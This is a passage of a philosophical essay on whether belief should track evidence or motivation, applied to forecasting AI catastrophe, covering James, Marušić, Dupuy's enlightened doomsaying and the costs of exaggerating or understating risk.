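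In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) defines evidentialism as the view that our evidence determines what we should believe. Evidentialists object to arguments like James's because the benefits of a belief are not evidence that it is true. If a billionaire offered you a million dollars to believe that the Earth is flat, you would have a reason to want the belief, but the offer wouldn't be evidence for it. You also probably couldn't form the belief just by deciding to.

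But an evidentialist can accept part of what James says. Suppose the climber has a 70% chance of not falling if she believes her chance is 70%, and a 40% chance if she believes it is 40%. Either belief would be accurate, as with the three forecasts above, so she can choose the more useful one without ignoring any evidence. James and the evidentialist conflict if she has to believe that she can't fall in order to have the 70% chance, because the evidence wouldn't support that belief.

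The climber's case also differs from AI in two ways that make James's argument less useful. First, her confidence affects her own muscles, but an AI researcher's confidence can only affect how hard the researcher and her colleagues work, not whether a superintelligent system will obey people. Second, the climber must jump. If she could wait for a rescue team, confidence might kill her by persuading her to jump, even if it improved her chance of landing safely. AI companies can still wait, so their leaders' confidence that they can control superintelligent AI may be more dangerous than their doubts.

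### Deciding and predicting

Marušić thinks evidentialism is wrong about our own future actions. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler consider someone who wants to run a marathon. She has an 80% chance of winning a place in a lottery and, if she wins, an 80% chance of running. Although a bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, she can't treat them the same way. She has to wait for the lottery result, but whether she runs is up to her, so she should respond to the evidence that it is difficult by training and strengthening her resolve, rather than by predicting that she may not bother.

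In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) concludes that when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe we will do it. Someone with excellent reasons to quit smoking can therefore rationally believe she will quit, even if most people who try fail. In *Promising to Try*, D'Cruz and Kalef reply that a responsible person who sees a significant chance of failure will usually promise only to try.

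Their advice seems better when other people will rely on the promise. If an AI company promises to stop training whenever a model seems dangerous, the public needs to know how likely the company is to keep its word under commercial pressure. Its managers can sincerely decide to keep the promise and still ask an outside body to enforce it. But people can also use predictions about themselves to avoid responsibility. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes someone who doesn't phone her mother because she predicts that she will say something hurtful, although she could call and be kind. A company head who says that his staff would cut corners under any safety agreement may be making the same excuse.

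Even if Marušić is right, his view covers only what is up to the person who holds the belief. A student can decide to spend ten years on AI safety and believe she will, even though many people who start such careers leave them. She can't decide that her research will work or that China and the United States will sign a treaty, so she needs ordinary evidence to believe either. A group of governments could perhaps decide together to sign the treaty, but they couldn't decide that it will be enough.

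### Hope without optimism

Much of the appeal of believing something for the sake of motivation comes from confusing three attitudes. The first is believing that AI will turn out well. The second is believing only that it could turn out well and that people's efforts affect the chance. The third is hoping and acting without being sure of either belief.

Believing that success is possible gives people a better reason to work on AI safety than being sure of it does. They don't have to adopt this belief just because it is useful, since ordinary evidence supports it, such as past cases of governments restraining technologies and the pauses in AI training in 2026.

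Hope requires less. A sailor whose boat has sunk at night may not know whether there is land within reach. He can hope that there is and start swimming without believing that he will get there, or even that he could, as long as he isn't certain that swimming is useless. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, suggests that it may be reasonable to swim for the shore even with no hope of reaching it. That would be a reason of dignity or duty, and few people working on AI safety need to rely on it, because few have good grounds for being certain that nothing can help.

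### Dupuy's enlightened doomsaying

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy recommends almost the opposite of James's faith. In his 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, he argued that people often know a catastrophe is coming but don't really believe it, and that they put off acting as long as it seems only one possibility among many. His remedy, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is to treat the catastrophe as destined so that people will prevent it.

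This seems self-defeating. If people prevent the catastrophe, it was not destined, so anyone who expects the plan to work has no reason to believe the prophecy. The biblical prophet Jonah had this problem. He announced that Nineveh would fall in 40 days, but the people repented, God spared the city, and Jonah was furious.

To illustrate the paradox, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% if forecasters announce a risk of zero, and falls linearly to 2% as the announced risk rises to 100%. The only accurate announcement, one that matches the risk it produces, is then about 34%. Announcing 100% would make people much safer, but it would be false, and it would work only on people who didn't know why the forecasters were saying it.

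Dupuy's answer distinguishes two ways of thinking about time. We usually picture the future as a set of branches we can choose among. In what he calls projected time, we treat the future as fixed and react to it, and our reactions help cause it. A prediction is then coherent only if people who believe it will act in a way that makes it come true, as in the 1954 proof. A plain prediction of catastrophe fails this test if people react by preventing it. Dupuy therefore says that people should fix on a future in which they avoid the catastrophe *barring an accident*. Because the accident remains part of that future, people still fear the catastrophe and stay careful.

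His model is nuclear deterrence. He thinks the nuclear powers avoided war less because their threats were believable than because everyone could see that a war might start by accident. He denies that the small remaining chance of an accident is an ordinary probability, since projected time has no separate branches to assign probabilities to.

A future can be fixed and still depend on what we do, as Chrysippus argued. Hieronymi gives the example of someone who is certain she will marry her partner but still has to decide to. But she wants to do what she predicts, whereas someone who predicts a catastrophe wants to be wrong, so the prediction gives her a reason to make it false. Dupuy avoids this problem only by predicting something milder than the catastrophe, and "we will be safe barring an accident" sounds much like an ordinary warning about a small risk.

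Dupuy is perhaps best read as trying to change how people react to a forecast, rather than the forecast itself. In the example above, people who hear that the risk is 2% do almost nothing, so the risk stays near 49%. If they reacted to a 2% risk as strongly as they would to certain disaster, the 2% forecast would be accurate. Dupuy hopes that people will react that strongly if they see the accident as part of their destiny. Whether they would is a question for psychologists, and seeing it that way could easily backfire by making people feel helpless.

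### Whether to exaggerate

The example also gives the strongest argument for exaggerating. If announcing a 100% risk of everyone dying would cut the actual risk from 34% to 2%, honesty seems far too harmful. Most people would lie to save one life, and this lie would save billions in expectation.

However, a forecaster who exaggerates may lose the trust she needs for later warnings. Suppose humanity faces several such dangers in turn, and people ignore her after one false alarm, which leaves the risk from each later danger at 50%. With two dangers, exaggerating about the first still gives a better chance of surviving both, 49% compared with 44% for honest forecasts. With three, honesty is better, at 29% compared with 25%. This assumes that people will still trust an honest forecaster after she puts the risk at 34% and nothing happens, which they should but may not.

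Exaggeration can also lead people to do the wrong things. A government that believes catastrophe is 95% likely might put its citizens under permanent surveillance or seize control of every AI company, when a true risk of 5% would justify only inspections and slower development. False optimism does similar damage. If a company's leaders try to keep up morale by telling staff that the safety problem is nearly solved, talented people may move to other projects. Voters also bear the burden of safety measures, and a forecaster who gives them a false figure is deciding for them whether to accept it.

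Forecasters may also deceive themselves. Someone who publicly puts the risk at 95% for years, and is praised by colleagues for it, may forget that she once thought it was 30%. She then can't tell when the danger has fallen or when a desperate plan is no longer justified. Incentives can also lead people to exaggerate without lying. Quiggin points out that before Y2K, anyone who argued for cheaper measures risked blame if computers failed, while anyone who argued for thorough repairs could credit them if nothing happened. AI companies have the opposite incentive, because they lose money if the public becomes too frightened to allow their products.

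Conditional forecasts often let a forecaster motivate people without exaggerating. In the example, she could say that the risk is about 50% if people do nothing, 34% if they react as she expects, and 2% if they treat the problem as an emergency. All three figures are true, and preventing the catastrophe wouldn't prove her wrong. Her listeners would still have to trust her about futures that never happened, and journalists would probably print only one of the figures.
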